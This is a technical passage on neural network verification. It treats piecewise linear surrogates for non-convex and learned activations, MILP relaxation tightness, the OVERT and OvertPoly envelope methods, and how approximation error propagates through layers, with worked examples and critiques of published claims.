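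The method can still be sound when the activation is non-convex. Its soundness proof requires the pre-activation intervals, local error bounds and big-M constants to be valid, which is possible for a curve of any shape. However, a non-convex activation can need more pieces, its surrogate can have a looser LP relaxation, and some shortcuts for convex or increasing functions give wrong bounds.

### Why oscillation takes more pieces

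Suppose a curve's slope stays between $-M$ and $M$. If the curve is convex, its slope can rise from $-M$ to $M$ only once, so the total change in slope is at most $2M$. A curve with $r$ alternating convex and concave stretches can change its slope by $2M$ on each of them, or $2Mr$ in total. On an interval of width $W$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\int \sqrt{|\psi''(z)|}\,dz \;\le\; \sqrt{W \int |\psi''(z)|\,dz} \;\le\; \sqrt{2MrW}.$$

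Dividing by $\sqrt{8e}$, as in the earlier estimate for pinned breakpoints, gives a limit of about $\tfrac12\sqrt{MrW/e}$ pieces.

Curves made of equally curved parabolic arcs can reach this limit. For example, $z^2/4$ on $[-2, 2]$ has slopes from $-1$ to $1$ and needs 10 pieces for an error of 0.01. A wave of four parabolic arcs on the same interval, with the same range of slopes, needs 20 for the same error.

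### Shortcuts that fail

On a convex stretch, chords never lie below the curve and tangents never lie above it. On a concave stretch, the reverse holds. For a convex curve, a verifier can therefore halve the range of the error variable from $[-e, e]$ to $[-e, 0]$.

Restricting the error $\epsilon$ to one sign would be a mistake for $\psi$. The chord from $(-1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$ is the line $z$. The curve is below it at $z = -0.5$, where $\psi(z) = -0.6875$, and above it at $z = 0.5$, where $\psi(z) = 0.6875$. On $[-1, 1]$, the output $y = \psi(z) - z$ ranges from about $-0.193$ to $0.193$. If $\epsilon$ were restricted to $[-0.193, 0]$, the solver would report that interval as the range of $y$ and wrongly prove that $y$ is never positive.

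A tangent can stop being a lower bound far from the point where the verifier drew it. The tangent to $\psi$ at $z = -0.5$ stays below the curve until $z = 1$, past the inflection point at 0, and then lies above it. At $z = 2$, the tangent's value is 2.125 and the curve's is $-1$. Checking the tangent only near the inflection point would not reveal the problem.

Another shortcut is to bound a function by its values at the ends of an interval. This works for monotone functions, which always increase or always decrease. Pulina and Tacchella's early method relied on it for the sigmoid, as Schwartz and colleagues explain. But $\psi$ equals 0 at both $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, so this shortcut would give bounds of zero for the whole interval, where $\psi$ ranges from $-1$ to 1. Dividing the interval does not necessarily help. On $[0.5, 1.5]$ the endpoint values are 0.6875 and 0.5625, which miss the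 peak of 1 in between. The next unit's pre-activation interval would then be too narrow.

Schwartz and colleagues mention a KAN variant that uses cubic Hermite splines to guarantee monotonicity. If every unit in a network is an increasing function, the output increases with every input. Evaluating the network once with all inputs at their lower limits and once with all at their upper limits then gives the exact minimum and maximum of the output. However, such a network cannot represent a quantity that rises and then falls as one input grows.

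Verifiers such as CROWN and DeepPoly bound an activation with one line above it and one below. These bounds remain valid for non-monotone activations, but Schwartz and colleagues caution that they can be coarse on wide intervals. For $\psi$ on $[-2, 2]$, the upper line must be at least 1 at $z = -2$ and $z = 1$, and the lower line must be at most $-1$ at $z = -1$ and $z = 2$. The pair that encloses the smallest area is therefore $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. These lines give the unit's range but no information about how its output depends on its input.

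### The relaxation of a zigzag

In the encoding with $k-1$ ReLUs, the solver relaxes each ReLU to the triangle below its chord over $[l, u]$ and multiplies the relaxed ReLU by the change in slope at its breakpoint.

If all the slope changes are positive, the surrogate is convex. Adding the lower edges of the triangles gives the surrogate itself, and adding the upper edges gives its chord from $l$ to $u$. These are the lower and upper edges of the surrogate's convex hull, so relaxing each ReLU separately is as tight as using the hull. The same is true if all the changes are negative, except that the surrogate is then the upper edge and the chord is the lower one.

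When the slope changes have both signs, the relaxation is always looser than the hull. Let $P$ be the sum of the terms with positive slope changes. The upper edge of the relaxation replaces $P$ with its chord, which lies strictly above $P$ everywhere inside the interval, so this edge never touches the surrogate there, yet it bends at every breakpoint with a negative slope change. The upper edge of the hull can bend only where it touches the surrogate, so the two edges differ. The same argument applies to the lower edge.

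A zigzag through $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$, $(3,1)$ and $(4,0)$ shows how large the difference can be. Its slopes are $1, -1, 1, -1$, which gives

$$\widehat\psi(z) = z - 2\max(0, z-1) + 2\max(0, z-2) - 2\max(0, z-3).$$

At $z = 2$ the relaxation allows the following values:

| ReLU | Coefficient | True value | Relaxed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0, z-1)$ | $-2$ | 1 | $[1, 1.5]$ |
| $\max(0, z-2)$ | $+2$ | 0 | $[0, 1]$ |
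| $\max(0, z-3)$ | $-2$ | 0 | $[0, 0.5]$ |

The highest possible sum is $2 - 2 + 2 - 0 = 2$ and the lowest is $2 - 3 + 0 - 1 = -2$. The true value is 0, and the convex hull allows only $[0, 1]$.

The gap widens quickly as the zigzag gets longer. With eight pieces of the same shape, the separately relaxed ReLUs allow $[-8, 8]$ at the centre, and with sixteen they allow $[-32, 32]$, while the hull still allows only $[0, 1]$.

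### What this does to branch-and-bound

Suppose a node adds the outputs of 16 four-piece zigzags with independent inputs, and the verifier must prove that the sum never exceeds 24. The true maximum is 16, and relaxing each unit to its convex hull proves this without splitting. Relaxing the ReLUs separately lets each unit contribute 2, so the bound is 32.

Splitting a unit at its middle breakpoint lowers its contribution to 1 in both subproblems. To bring the total down to 24, the solver must split eight units this way along every path, which produces $2^8 = 256$ subproblems. With 40 units and a limit of 60, it produces more than a million. Splitting at an outer breakpoint leaves the unit's contribution at 2 in both subproblems unless the solver also recomputes the big-M constants.

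Constraining each unit's output to its range, $0 \le v \le 1$, would settle this example, but the relaxation would still be looser than the convex hull. For the output $y = \widehat\psi(z) - z$, the true maximum and the hull's upper bound are both 0. Relaxing the ReLUs separately gives a bound of 1, and adding the range constraint lowers it only to 0.5.

### What the incremental encoding repairs

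In the incremental encoding, the filled fractions $\delta_i$ of the pieces keep their left-to-right order even when the solver relaxes the binary variables:

$$1 \ge \delta_1 \ge \delta_2 \ge \delta_3 \ge \delta_4 \ge 0.$$

The corners of this region are the points where the first few pieces are full and the rest are empty. They correspond exactly to the five corners of the zigzag, so the relaxation is the convex hull.

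We can use the same variables to see what goes wrong with separate ReLUs. If $t_1, t_2, t_3$ are the outputs of the three ReLUs, the filled fractions are $z - t_1$, $t_1 - t_2$, $t_2 - t_3$ and $t_3$. The false value of 2 at $z = 2$ comes from $t_1 = t_2 = 1$ and $t_3 = 0$, so the first and third pieces are full while the second is empty. For the false value of $-2$, the second piece is 150 percent full and the third is $-50$ percent full.

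A verifier that already uses the ReLU encoding can therefore recover the hull by adding the inequalities

$$1 \ge z - t_1 \ge t_1 - t_2 \ge t_2 - t_3 \ge t_3 \ge 0,$$

which need no new binary variables. (If the pieces have different widths, each difference must be divided by the width of its piece.)

This repair applies to one unit at a time. Suppose a second unit has the surrogate $1 - \widehat\psi(z)$ and the same input $z$, and a later layer adds the two outputs. The sum is always 1, but at $z = 2$ each hull allows $[0, 1]$, so the relaxation allows any sum from 0 to 2. Splitting at $z = 2$ does not help, because the relaxation allows the same range at $z = 1$ in the left half and at $z = 3$ in the right half. The separate hulls do not capture how the two outputs are related through their shared input.

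The ideal formulation of Anh-Nguyen and Huchette has the same limitation. It covers non-convex activations, including those with jumps, where the program may use either value at the jump, but it models each neuron separately and then combines the models. A convex hull of the whole network would remove the looseness, but computing it is generally as hard as the verification problem.

### OVERT: one bound above and one below

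An envelope can replace a surrogate with an error variable. It consists of one piecewise linear function above the curve and another below it. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) uses envelopes to verify machines controlled by neural networks. The networks usually have ReLU activations, and the curves come from the machines' equations of motion.

The method first rewrites each equation as a chain of simple steps. For example, it splits $\sin(x^2 + y - \log z)$ into a square, a logarithm, a sum and a sine. It turns products into functions of one input through $xy = \exp(\log x + \log y)$, after shifting and scaling the variables to make them positive. It then bounds each one-input function in four steps:

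1. It splits the interval at the inflection points. Both bounds must meet the curve at these points and at the ends of the interval, so that the bounds for neighbouring stretches join up.
2. On a convex stretch it uses chords for the upper bound and tangents for the lower bound. On a concave stretch it does the reverse.
3. It moves the breakpoints to minimize the area between each bound and the curve.
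4. It shifts the upper bound up and the lower bound down by a small amount to cover rounding errors.

For chords on a curve $f$, the best position $c$ of a breakpoint between neighbours at $p$ and $q$ satisfies

$$(q - p)\,f'(c) = f(q) - f(p).$$

The tangent at $c$ is parallel to the line between the two neighbouring breakpoints. Replacing that line with two chords that meet at $c$ removes a triangle from the area. The triangle is largest when $c$ is where the curve is farthest from the line, which is where the slopes agree. This argument holds the neighbours fixed. Sidrane and colleagues observed that solving the conditions for all breakpoints together appears to give the smallest area, but they do not prove it. A poor solution makes the bound looser but still valid, because any chord of a convex curve is an upper bound.

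The best place for a tangent to touch the curve is the midpoint of its piece. The area under a straight line over a fixed interval equals the width times the line's height at the midpoint. On a concave stretch, the tangent at the midpoint touches the curve there, and every other tangent is higher at that point. The exceptions are the first and last tangents of a stretch, which must touch the curve at the ends of the stretch.

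On $[-2, 0]$, where $\psi$ is convex, two chords meet at $z \approx -1.155$. The tangents at the two endpoints meet at $(-1.333, -2)$, which is 1.19 below the curve's value of about $-0.81$ there. This gap results from fixing the tangents at the endpoints. Adding a third tangent between them reduces the largest gap to 0.35.

OVERT needs no correction for errors between sample points, because convexity guarantees the bounds everywhere, but it does need the location of every inflection point. The implementation can find these for a short list of functions, including sine, exponential, logarithm and tanh. They are easy to find for a cubic spline, since the second derivative is linear on each cell. A sum of Gaussian bumps requires a root finder that provably finds every inflection point. If the root finder misses one, the chords and tangents beyond it may be on the wrong side of the curve.

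Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with two other tools on a pendulum over 25 time steps and a cart with a rotating mass over 15. To prove that the pendulum stayed within its limit, OVERT took 99 seconds when it computed the set of reachable states at each step, and 77 seconds when it only searched for a violation. The set-based tool NNV finished in 483 seconds, but its sets were too loose to prove the property. The nonlinear solver dReal did not finish within 12 hours. On the cart, the same two OVERT methods took 232 and 79 seconds, respectively. NNV ran out of time, and dReal took about three and a half hours. NNV did not support discrete time steps, so Sidrane and colleagues added this themselves, and a version from its own developers might do better.

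Sidrane and colleagues chose enough pieces to keep the relative error below 2 percent and found that adding more hardly slowed the solver. The ReLUs of the control network determined most of the running time. This finding is unlikely to carry over to a KAN, where all the binary variables come from approximated curves. In the one test with curved activations, a network with 25 tanh nodes, the computed sets stayed close to simulated trajectories. Even so, they do not expect such networks to scale as well as ReLU networks.

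### OvertPoly: enclosures for several variables

OVERT treats a product as a chain of constraints, and long chains become slow to solve. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) bounds functions of several variables directly with an algorithm called OvertPoly. OvertPoly places a grid over the input region and stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point. It then divides the grid into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and joins the values with flat faces. The region between the upper and lower faces is the polyhedral enclosure, which must contain the function's graph.

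To bound $v\cos\theta$, which gives a car's forward motion at speed $v$ and heading $\theta$, OvertPoly first bounds $v$ and $\cos\theta$ separately, using OVERT for the cosine. It then extends both bounds to the same two-dimensional grid and combines them. For a sum, it adds the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together. For a product, it takes each factor's lowest and highest values on a grid cell and multiplies the resulting intervals. Where several cells meet, it keeps the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound, so that the interpolated bounds hold in every cell.

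Multiplying intervals this way gives loose bounds. If $x$ lies in $[1, 2]$ and $y$ in $[0, 1]$, the bounds allow any product from 0 to 2. OvertPoly can tighten them with McCormick inequalities, four linear inequalities built from the limits of $x$ and $y$. At $x = 1.5$ and $y = 0.5$, where the product is 0.75, these allow only $[0.5, 1]$. In a five-step test with a car, the inequalities made the final set of states 56 percent smaller and increased the running time from about 20 to 24 seconds.

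The main comparison is with OVERTVerify, the verification tool based on OVERT. The last column shows how much larger the volume of the final set of states is with OvertPoly.

| System | OVERTVerify | OvertPoly | Additional volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.7 s | 1.1 s | 0.5% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 111 s | 12 s | 1.5% |
| Cart with rotating mass | 984 s | 562 s | 3.5% |
| Car | 16,348 s | 3,941 s | 59% |

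OvertPoly is faster on the three larger systems but always less precise, and it loses the most precision on the car, whose equations contain products. The trade-off was more extreme in a test with six state variables. When the program covered 20 time steps at once, OVERTVerify's sets were several orders of magnitude smaller than OvertPoly's, but its running time had already exceeded three hours at three steps. OvertPoly's running time stayed below three hours at all 20.

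Akinwande and colleagues also tried a logarithmic encoding, which greatly reduces the number of binary variables for the enclosures. It shortened the running time by 32 percent for the cart and 16 percent for the car. They conclude that the number of binary variables is not the main reason for long running times. Adding 100 inequalities from a stronger ReLU formulation shortened the running time by 41 percent for the cart but lengthened it by 17 percent for the car.

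OvertPoly supports only control networks with ReLU activations, so these results do not measure its performance on learned activations. It would offer little inside a KAN, because every unit has one input. It could be useful for the equations of motion of a machine controlled by a KAN.

### Envelope or band

A surrogate with an error variable between $-e$ and $e$ describes a band of constant width $2e$ around the surrogate. The band is wider than necessary where the surrogate is accurate, and half of it is unnecessary wherever a pinned chord spans a purely convex or concave stretch. An envelope avoids this excess width and touches the curve at both ends of the interval, where the extremes of an output often occur. However, its upper and lower bounds have different breakpoints, so each bound needs its own binary variables.

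There is also a middle course. The verifier can keep one surrogate, add a binary variable $w_0$ that records on which side of the inflection point the input lies, and restrict the sign of the error accordingly. For $\psi$, with $w_0 = 1$ on the right, the constraint is

$$-e\,(1 - w_0) \le \epsilon \le e\,w_0.$$

The table compares these options for $\psi$ on $[-2, 2]$. The five-piece surrogate has breakpoints at $\pm1$ and $\pm1.5$ and an error of 0.193. The envelope follows OVERT's rules, with two pieces for each bound on each stretch, but omits the small shift for rounding. The count of binary variables assumes one per breakpoint.

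| Model of the unit | Binary variables | Largest width | Computed range of $\psi(z) - z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band, 3 pieces | 2 | 1.13 | $[-3.565, 3.565]$ |
| Band, 5 pieces | 4 | 0.39 | $[-3.193, 3.193]$ |
| 5 pieces, sign of error restricted | 5 | 0.19 | $[-3, 3]$ |
| Envelope, 4 pieces per bound | 6 | 1.45 | $[-3, 3]$ |

The true range is $[-3, 3]$. The envelope gives this range because it is exact at $z = \pm2$, but elsewhere it is much wider than the five-piece band. A third tangent on each stretch reduces the envelope's largest width to 0.77 but raises the number of binary variables to eight. OVERT's own formulas need even more binary variables because they build each bound from minimum and maximum operations. A four-piece bound contains eight of these operations, each of which can require a binary variable, while the incremental encoding needs only three binary variables for the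 same bound.

For a convex unit, by contrast, the lower bound can consist of any number of tangents, each of which is a single linear inequality without a binary variable. Only the chords above the curve need binary variables. Part of this advantage remains for $\psi$, because tangents at points between $-2$ and $-1$ stay below the curve on the whole of $[-2, 2]$ and need no binary variables. Tangents at points between $-1$ and 0 eventually cross the curve, so using them requires a binary variable to switch them off.

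Envelopes therefore suit functions with few inflection points, such as exponentials or a sine over a short interval, but a learned activation can have many. A cubic spline with five cells can have an inflection point in each, which divides it into six stretches, alternately convex and concave. OVERT needs at least one chord or two tangents on every stretch, so each bound has at least nine pieces, even where a single line would be accurate enough because the curve is nearly straight. A surrogate with a measured error can cover such small wiggles with one line, as the middle piece of the five-piece surrogate does at $z = 0$.

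## How local errors add up across layers

A local error bound limits the difference between a unit and its surrogate at the same input. When surrogates replace all the units of a network, those in later layers also receive slightly wrong inputs because the earlier surrogates have errors. The global error bound $\delta$ covers both effects. It is a proven limit on $|f(x) - \hat f(x)|$ for every input $x$ in the set under study, where $f$ is the original network and $\hat f$ is the network of surrogates without error variables.

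The MILP with error variables is sound without $\delta$, but the bound is still useful. It tells us before the solver runs how far the solver's answer can be from the true range, and its terms show which units' errors matter most.

### The gap after one layer

Suppose that the slope of a unit $\psi$ stays between $-M$ and $M$, and that its surrogate has local error bound $e$. The unit receives $z$ in the original network and $\hat z$ in the surrogate network. Adding and subtracting $\psi(\hat z)$ gives

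$$|\psi(z) - \widehat\psi(\hat z)| \;\le\; |\psi(z) - \psi(\hat z)| + |\psi(\hat z) - \widehat\psi(\hat z)| \;\le\; M\,|z - \hat z| + e.$$

If the unit's input is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, the gap $|z - \hat z|$ is at most the sum of the earlier gaps, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. For a whole layer, this becomes

$$d_l \;\le\; M_l\,|W_l|\,d_{l-1} + e_l, \qquad d_0 = 0.$$

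Here $d_l$ lists the gaps of the units in layer $l$, and $e_l$ lists their local error bounds. The matrix $|W_l|$ contains the absolute values of the weights, and $M_l$ multiplies each unit's entry by that unit's steepest slope. The recursion starts from zero because both networks receive the same input.

For example, a network can compute $x^4$ on $[-1, 1]$ by squaring twice. Let the surrogate for the first square be $|x|$, with $e_1 = \tfrac14$. The second unit receives values in $[0, 1]$, where a pinned surrogate with a breakpoint at $\tfrac12$ has $e_2 = \tfrac1{16}$. The second unit has slope at most 2 on this interval, so the gap at the output is at most $2 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} = 0.5625$.

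### Sensitivity weights

With one unit per layer and all weights equal to 1, three layers give

$$\delta = e_3 + M_3\,e_2 + M_3 M_2\,e_1.$$

Each local error bound enters once, multiplied by the slopes of the units that come after it. The same holds for any layered network:

$$\delta = \sum_u S_u\, e_u.$$

The factor $S_u$ is the sensitivity weight of unit $u$. For a unit that feeds the output directly, it is the absolute value of the connecting weight. For an earlier unit, it follows from the units $v$ that receive its output through weights $w_{vu}$:

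$$S_u = \sum_v |w_{vu}|\, M_v\, S_v.$$

In a KAN the nodes only add, so all the weights $w_{vu}$ are 1 and the units in the last layer have $S = 1$. In the first version of their article, from February 2026, Schwartz and colleagues treat only KANs and describe $S_u$ as a sum over all paths from the unit to the output. Each path contributes the product of the steepest slopes of the later units on it.

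Suppose unit $A$ leads to a node with two outgoing units, $B$ and $C$. Unit $B$ has a steepest slope of 2 and leads to unit $D$, whose steepest slope is 1.5. Unit $C$ has a steepest slope of 0.5 and leads to unit $E$, whose steepest slope is 4. The output is the sum of $D$ and $E$. The path through $B$ and $D$ contributes $2 \cdot 1.5 = 3$ and the path through $C$ and $E$ contributes $0.5 \cdot 4 = 2$, so $S_A = 3 + 2 = 5$. An error of 0.01 in $A$ can therefore change the output by at most $5 \cdot 0.01 = 0.05$.

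Listing the paths is impractical in larger networks. If six layers of ten nodes lie between a unit and the output, a million paths connect them. The formula for $S_u$ avoids this by working backwards from the output, which takes a few hundred multiplications in the same network. A network with several outputs needs a separate set of sensitivity weights for each one.

(The overview diagram in the first version gives the last unit's error a weight of 0.2, although that unit's output is the network's output. By the theorem in the same article, the weight should be 1. The numbers in the diagram seem to be only illustrative.)

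### Growth with depth and width

If every layer multiplies the incoming gap by the same factor $g$ and adds the same error $e$, the gap after $K$ layers is at most

$$e\,(1 + g + g^2 + \cdots + g^{K-1}).$$

For $e = 0.01$ this gives the following bounds:

| Growth factor $g$ | 5 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 295 |

When $g$ is below 1, each layer shrinks the errors it receives, and the total never exceeds $e/(1-g)$, however deep the network is. When $g$ is above 1, the total grows exponentially with depth, and most of it comes from the first layers. With $g = 3$ and five layers, the first layer contributes 0.81 of the total error of 1.21, and the last contributes 0.01. Lowering the total to 0.1 by reducing all errors equally would require about 3.5 times as many pieces per unit, since the error is inversely proportional to the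 square of the number of pieces. Reducing the errors with the largest sensitivity weights first would take fewer pieces.

Width has a similar effect. In a KAN, $g$ equals the number of units leading into a node times the steepest slope of the next unit. Each output of the weather-forecasting KAN depends on 16 units in the last layer and 2,688 in the first. If every unit has a local error bound of 0.01 and a steepest slope of 1, the last layer contributes 0.16 to $\delta$ and the first contributes 26.88. To bring $\delta$ below 1, the local error bounds would have to average less than 0.00037.

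### Why the bound is usually too large

In the $x^4$ example, the largest gap between the two networks is about 0.311, against a bound of 0.5625. It occurs at $x \approx \pm 0.72$, where the first surrogate is off by 0.20 rather than its maximum of 0.25. The second unit receives 0.52 in the original network and 0.72 in the surrogate network. Its average slope between those inputs is 1.24, but the recursion uses the steepest slope on the whole interval, 2.

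Using the steepest slope can overstate the gap much more when a curve is steep only near the ends of its interval. The unit $(3z - z^3)/2$ on $[-2, 2]$ has slope $-4.5$ at $z = \pm2$ and slope zero at $z = \pm1$. The recursion multiplies every incoming error by 4.5, even if the unit's inputs are usually close to 1. These factors multiply over several layers, even if no single input reaches the steepest part of every unit on a path.

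Taking absolute values of the slopes also removes cancellation. Suppose a node with values in $[-1, 1]$ feeds the units $z^2$ and $1 - z^2$, and a later layer adds their outputs. The sum is always 1, so an error in the node's value does not affect it, but the path formula adds the two steepest slopes and gives a sensitivity weight of 4. A verifier can recover most of this cancellation by keeping the signs of the slopes and bounding them on short subintervals. On a subinterval of length 0.1, the slope of $z^2$ varies by at most 0.2 and the slope of $1 - z^2$ is its negative, so interval arithmetic bounds the sum of the slopes between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, which reduces the sensitivity weight from 4 to 0.2.

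Finally, the total error can equal the sum only if all units reach their maximum errors at the same input, with signs that reinforce each other. This is unlikely when there are thousands of units. In the calculation for the weather-forecasting KAN, 2,704 errors of size 0.01 with independent random signs would typically add up to about 0.5, one fiftieth of $\delta$. A proof cannot rely on this estimate, because the errors are fixed functions of the same inputs, and some input may make them add up to much more.

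### When the surrogate's inputs leave the interval

The first form of the recursion uses the local error at $\hat z$, so each unit's input in the surrogate network must also stay within the range where the verifier has bounded that unit's slope and error.

In the first version, Schwartz and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that every unit is zero outside an interval $[-L, L]$ and stating the inequality for all inputs. However, their assumptions allow a unit to jump at the ends of that interval. A unit that equals 1 inside the interval and 0 outside has slope zero inside, but no finite slope bound holds across $L$, because two inputs on either side of $L$ give outputs that differ by 1 no matter how close together they are.

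Widening the intervals in advance is not the only remedy. A verifier can also add and subtract $\widehat\psi(z)$ instead of $\psi(\hat z)$:

$$|\psi(z) - \widehat\psi(\hat z)| \;\le\; |\psi(z) - \widehat\psi(z)| + |\widehat\psi(z) - \widehat\psi(\hat z)| \;\le\; e + \widehat M\,|z - \hat z|.$$

Here $\widehat M$ is the steepest slope of the surrogate. This version needs the local error only at the true input $z$, which is guaranteed to lie in the interval. The surrogate's slopes are known everywhere if its first and last pieces continue in a straight line beyond the interval.

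A pinned surrogate is never steeper than its curve, so $\widehat M \le M$ and the bound from the first recursion holds even when the surrogate's inputs leave the interval. Using $\widehat M$ instead of $M$ can make the bound smaller. In the $x^4$ example, the second surrogate has slopes $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$, so $\delta$ falls from 0.5625 to $\tfrac32 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} = 0.4375$. A surrogate with free breakpoints can be steeper than the curve, and $\delta$ must then be computed with $\widehat M$.

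### Adding the error afterwards or keeping it in the program

A verifier can use the errors in two ways. It can solve the MILP for the surrogate network without error variables and then widen the resulting range by $\delta$ on each side. Or it can include in the MILP an error variable for every unit, as Schwartz and colleagues do.

For $x^4$ on $[-1, 1]$, the true function and the surrogate network both have range $[0, 1]$, and the first method gives $[-0.4375, 1.4375]$. With error variables, the second unit's input is $|x| + \epsilon_1$, which lies in $[-0.25, 1.25]$. Extending the surrogate to that interval and adding $\epsilon_2$ gives $[-0.1875, 1.4375]$. The lower bound is tighter because the surrogate's slope near zero is $\tfrac12$ and the program uses the local slope. If the big-M constants also keep the second unit's input within its pre-activation interval $[0, 1]$, the range shrinks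 to $[-0.0625, 1.0625]$.

Error variables never give a looser range than adding $\delta$, as long as no surrogate is steeper than the slope bound used for its unit in $\delta$. To prove this, take any solution of the program with error variables and run the error-free surrogate network on the same network input. Let a unit receive $z$ in the first and $\hat z$ in the second. Its outputs differ by

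$$|\widehat\psi(z) + \epsilon - \widehat\psi(\hat z)| \;\le\; \widehat M\,|z - \hat z| + e.$$

This is the same recursion as before, so the two final outputs differ by at most $\delta$. Every output that the program with error variables allows is therefore within $\delta$ of an output of the surrogate network. The program's maximum output is at most the surrogate network's maximum plus $\delta$, and its minimum is at least the surrogate network's minimum minus $\delta$.

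The program with error variables also accounts for some of the cancellation that $\delta$ ignores. If one unit's error reaches the output along two paths with opposite effects, the same variable $\epsilon$ appears in both and the effects cancel. The program cannot capture dependence between the errors of different units, because each error variable may take any value in its range regardless of the others' values.

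The first method's big-M constants must cover the surrogate network's inputs as well as the original network's. Otherwise the range plus $\delta$ may not contain the true range.

### How far the reported bound can be from the truth

Let $y^*$ be the true maximum of $f$, let $\hat y^*$ be the maximum of the error-free surrogate network, and let $U$ be the upper bound from the program with error variables. The outputs of the two networks never differ by more than $\delta$, so their maxima do not either. Combining this with the previous result gives

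$$y^* \;\le\; U \;\le\; \hat y^* + \delta \;\le\; y^* + 2\delta.$$

Both methods therefore report an upper bound within $2\delta$ of the true maximum and a lower bound within $2\delta$ of the true minimum. Either method can prove that the output stays below $c$ if the true maximum is at most $c - 2\delta$. This assumes the solver runs until its best solution and its proven bound agree. If it stops earlier, the required margin grows by the remaining difference between the two.

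In the first version, Schwartz and colleagues claim more than this. They define the task as finding bounds at most $\delta$ away from the tightest possible ones, and state that their method guarantees this. They use the same symbol for the limit on the gap between the original network and the surrogate network. If both uses refer to the same number, the claim is false, as a small KAN with two hidden nodes can show. Its output is

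$$y = x^2 - 4\left(x - \tfrac12\right)^2, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

Let the surrogate for $x^2$ be the single chord $x$, with $e = \tfrac14$, and let the surrogate for the other curve have enough pieces that its error is negligible. The last layer only adds, so $\delta \approx 0.25$. The true maximum is $\tfrac13$, at $x = \tfrac23$. The surrogate network peaks at about 0.5625, at $x = \tfrac58$, and the error variable raises this to about 0.8125. The reported bound is 0.48 too high, almost twice $\delta$.

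The surrogate may exceed the true function by up to $\delta$ where the maximum occurs, and the program must then add as much as $\delta$ more because the direction of the error is unknown, so the bound can be off by up to $2\delta$. To guarantee bounds within $\delta$, the verifier can build surrogates with a global error bound of $\delta/2$, which takes about 41 percent more pieces. The later version of the article no longer makes the claim. In the first version's experiments, the solver could also stop while its best solution and proven bound were still 15 or 20 percent apart, so the published ranges would not have had this guarantee even with smaller surrogate errors.

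### Comparing two copies of a network

The error can double again when a program compares two copies of the same network. Schwartz and colleagues did this in the first version to measure how strongly a small change in one input affects a KAN's output. They changed one input of the second copy by up to 0.01 and maximized the difference between the two outputs. The largest difference was 8.6 °C for the weather-forecasting KAN, after a change in vapour pressure, and 23.8 degrees for the prosthesis KAN, after a change in the most recent knee angle. They present these as changes that can happen, and recommend training methods that limit the network's slopes.

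The two reported output changes are upper limits, so they do not establish that. If each copy of the network has its own error variables, as in their encoding, one copy's errors can raise its output while the other's lower it. Two identical inputs can then appear to produce outputs $2\delta$ apart. A real change of 8.6 from an input change of 0.01 would require an average slope of 860, and the prosthesis result would require 2,380. Running the original network on the inputs the solver found would show how much of each change is real.

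Setting $e = 0$ in the recursion gives a check that needs no surrogates. The recursion then applies to the original network at two different inputs, and the output changes by at most 0.01 times the sum of the slope products over all paths from the changed input. The same recursion bounds how much each unit's output can differ between the copies. Adding these bounds to the program as linear constraints would prevent the error variables from turning small differences into large ones.

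### Error from relaxation instead of fitting

*The Cost of Relaxation* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, April 2026) measures how far errors spread when a verifier drops the binary variables of a ReLU network and keeps only the LP relaxation. It compares the original network with a fully relaxed one, in which every ReLU with inputs in $[l, u]$ follows the upper edge of its relaxation, the straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. Every layer is then linear, so the fully relaxed network is just a linear function of its input.

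The recursion above also applies here. The slope of a ReLU is at most 1, and the largest distance between the ReLU and the line, $u|l|/(u-l)$, replaces $e$. This distance also tends to grow from layer to layer, because interval bound propagation widens the intervals. Papamichail and colleagues argue that the error grows exponentially with depth if every weight, multiplied by the slope of the corresponding line, has an absolute value of at least 1.

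That condition is not enough for a proof, because positive and negative terms can cancel. For instance, the square of the matrix with rows $(1, -1)$ and $(1, -1)$ is zero. The fully relaxed network also gives only a lower bound on the worst relaxation error, because the program allows some ReLUs to stay exact while others move to their lines, which can change the output more.

Their depth experiment used 30 random networks with increasing numbers of layers, starting from one hidden layer. The networks had 100 inputs, 10 outputs and between 2 and 100 nodes in each layer, with random weights and biases between $-1$ and 1. The average distance between the original and the fully relaxed outputs over 100,000 random inputs grew roughly exponentially with depth. It also rose steadily as a share of the interval bound on the output.

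The experiment supports the general pattern but not the specific condition. The weights were at most 1 in absolute value, and the slopes of the lines are below 1 for any ReLU that can be in both phases, so the condition practically never held. The errors probably grew because each layer adds many terms. With about 50 nodes per layer and an average absolute weight of one half, each layer can multiply errors by about 25. The measured distances also do not show the error of a valid relaxation, because Papamichail and colleagues computed the relaxation for inputs within 0.025 of zero but drew the test inputs from the whole cube $[-1, 1]^{100}$. Outside the small box, a line may no longer lie above its ReLU.

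They tested the effect of the input radius on two trained image classifiers. One recognized handwritten digits with 90 percent accuracy and had a single hidden layer of 32 nodes, and the other recognized items of clothing with 76 percent accuracy and had hidden layers of 64 and 32 nodes. For one image per class, they raised the radius from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and drew 10,000 inputs at each radius. The average distance grew approximately linearly with the radius. The share of inputs that the relaxed network put in a different class stayed low up to some radius, which depended on the class, and then rose steeply. It approached 100 percent from a radius of about 0.5, which is half the range of a pixel value.

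Linear growth is plausible because doubling both $l$ and $u$ doubles the largest distance between a ReLU and its line. The same doubling typically quadruples the error of a surrogate refitted with the same number of pieces. More importantly, branch-and-bound can remove relaxation error, given enough time, by fixing binary variables, but fitting error remains after the solver finishes and only a better surrogate reduces it.

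Papamichail and colleagues also use "sound" and "complete" in reverse. They call the relaxation complete but unsound because it allows outputs that the network cannot produce. This makes sense when checking whether the network can reach a certain output, since the relaxation may wrongly indicate that it can. For a safety proof, the relaxation is sound but incomplete. They acknowledge this when they note that the MILP would also certify every region that the relaxation certifies as robust.

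### Tighter units can give a looser network

A more accurate surrogate can give a wider range. Lowering any local error bound lowers $\delta$, but the inequality then guarantees only that the reported range is within a smaller distance of the true range, not that it is narrower.

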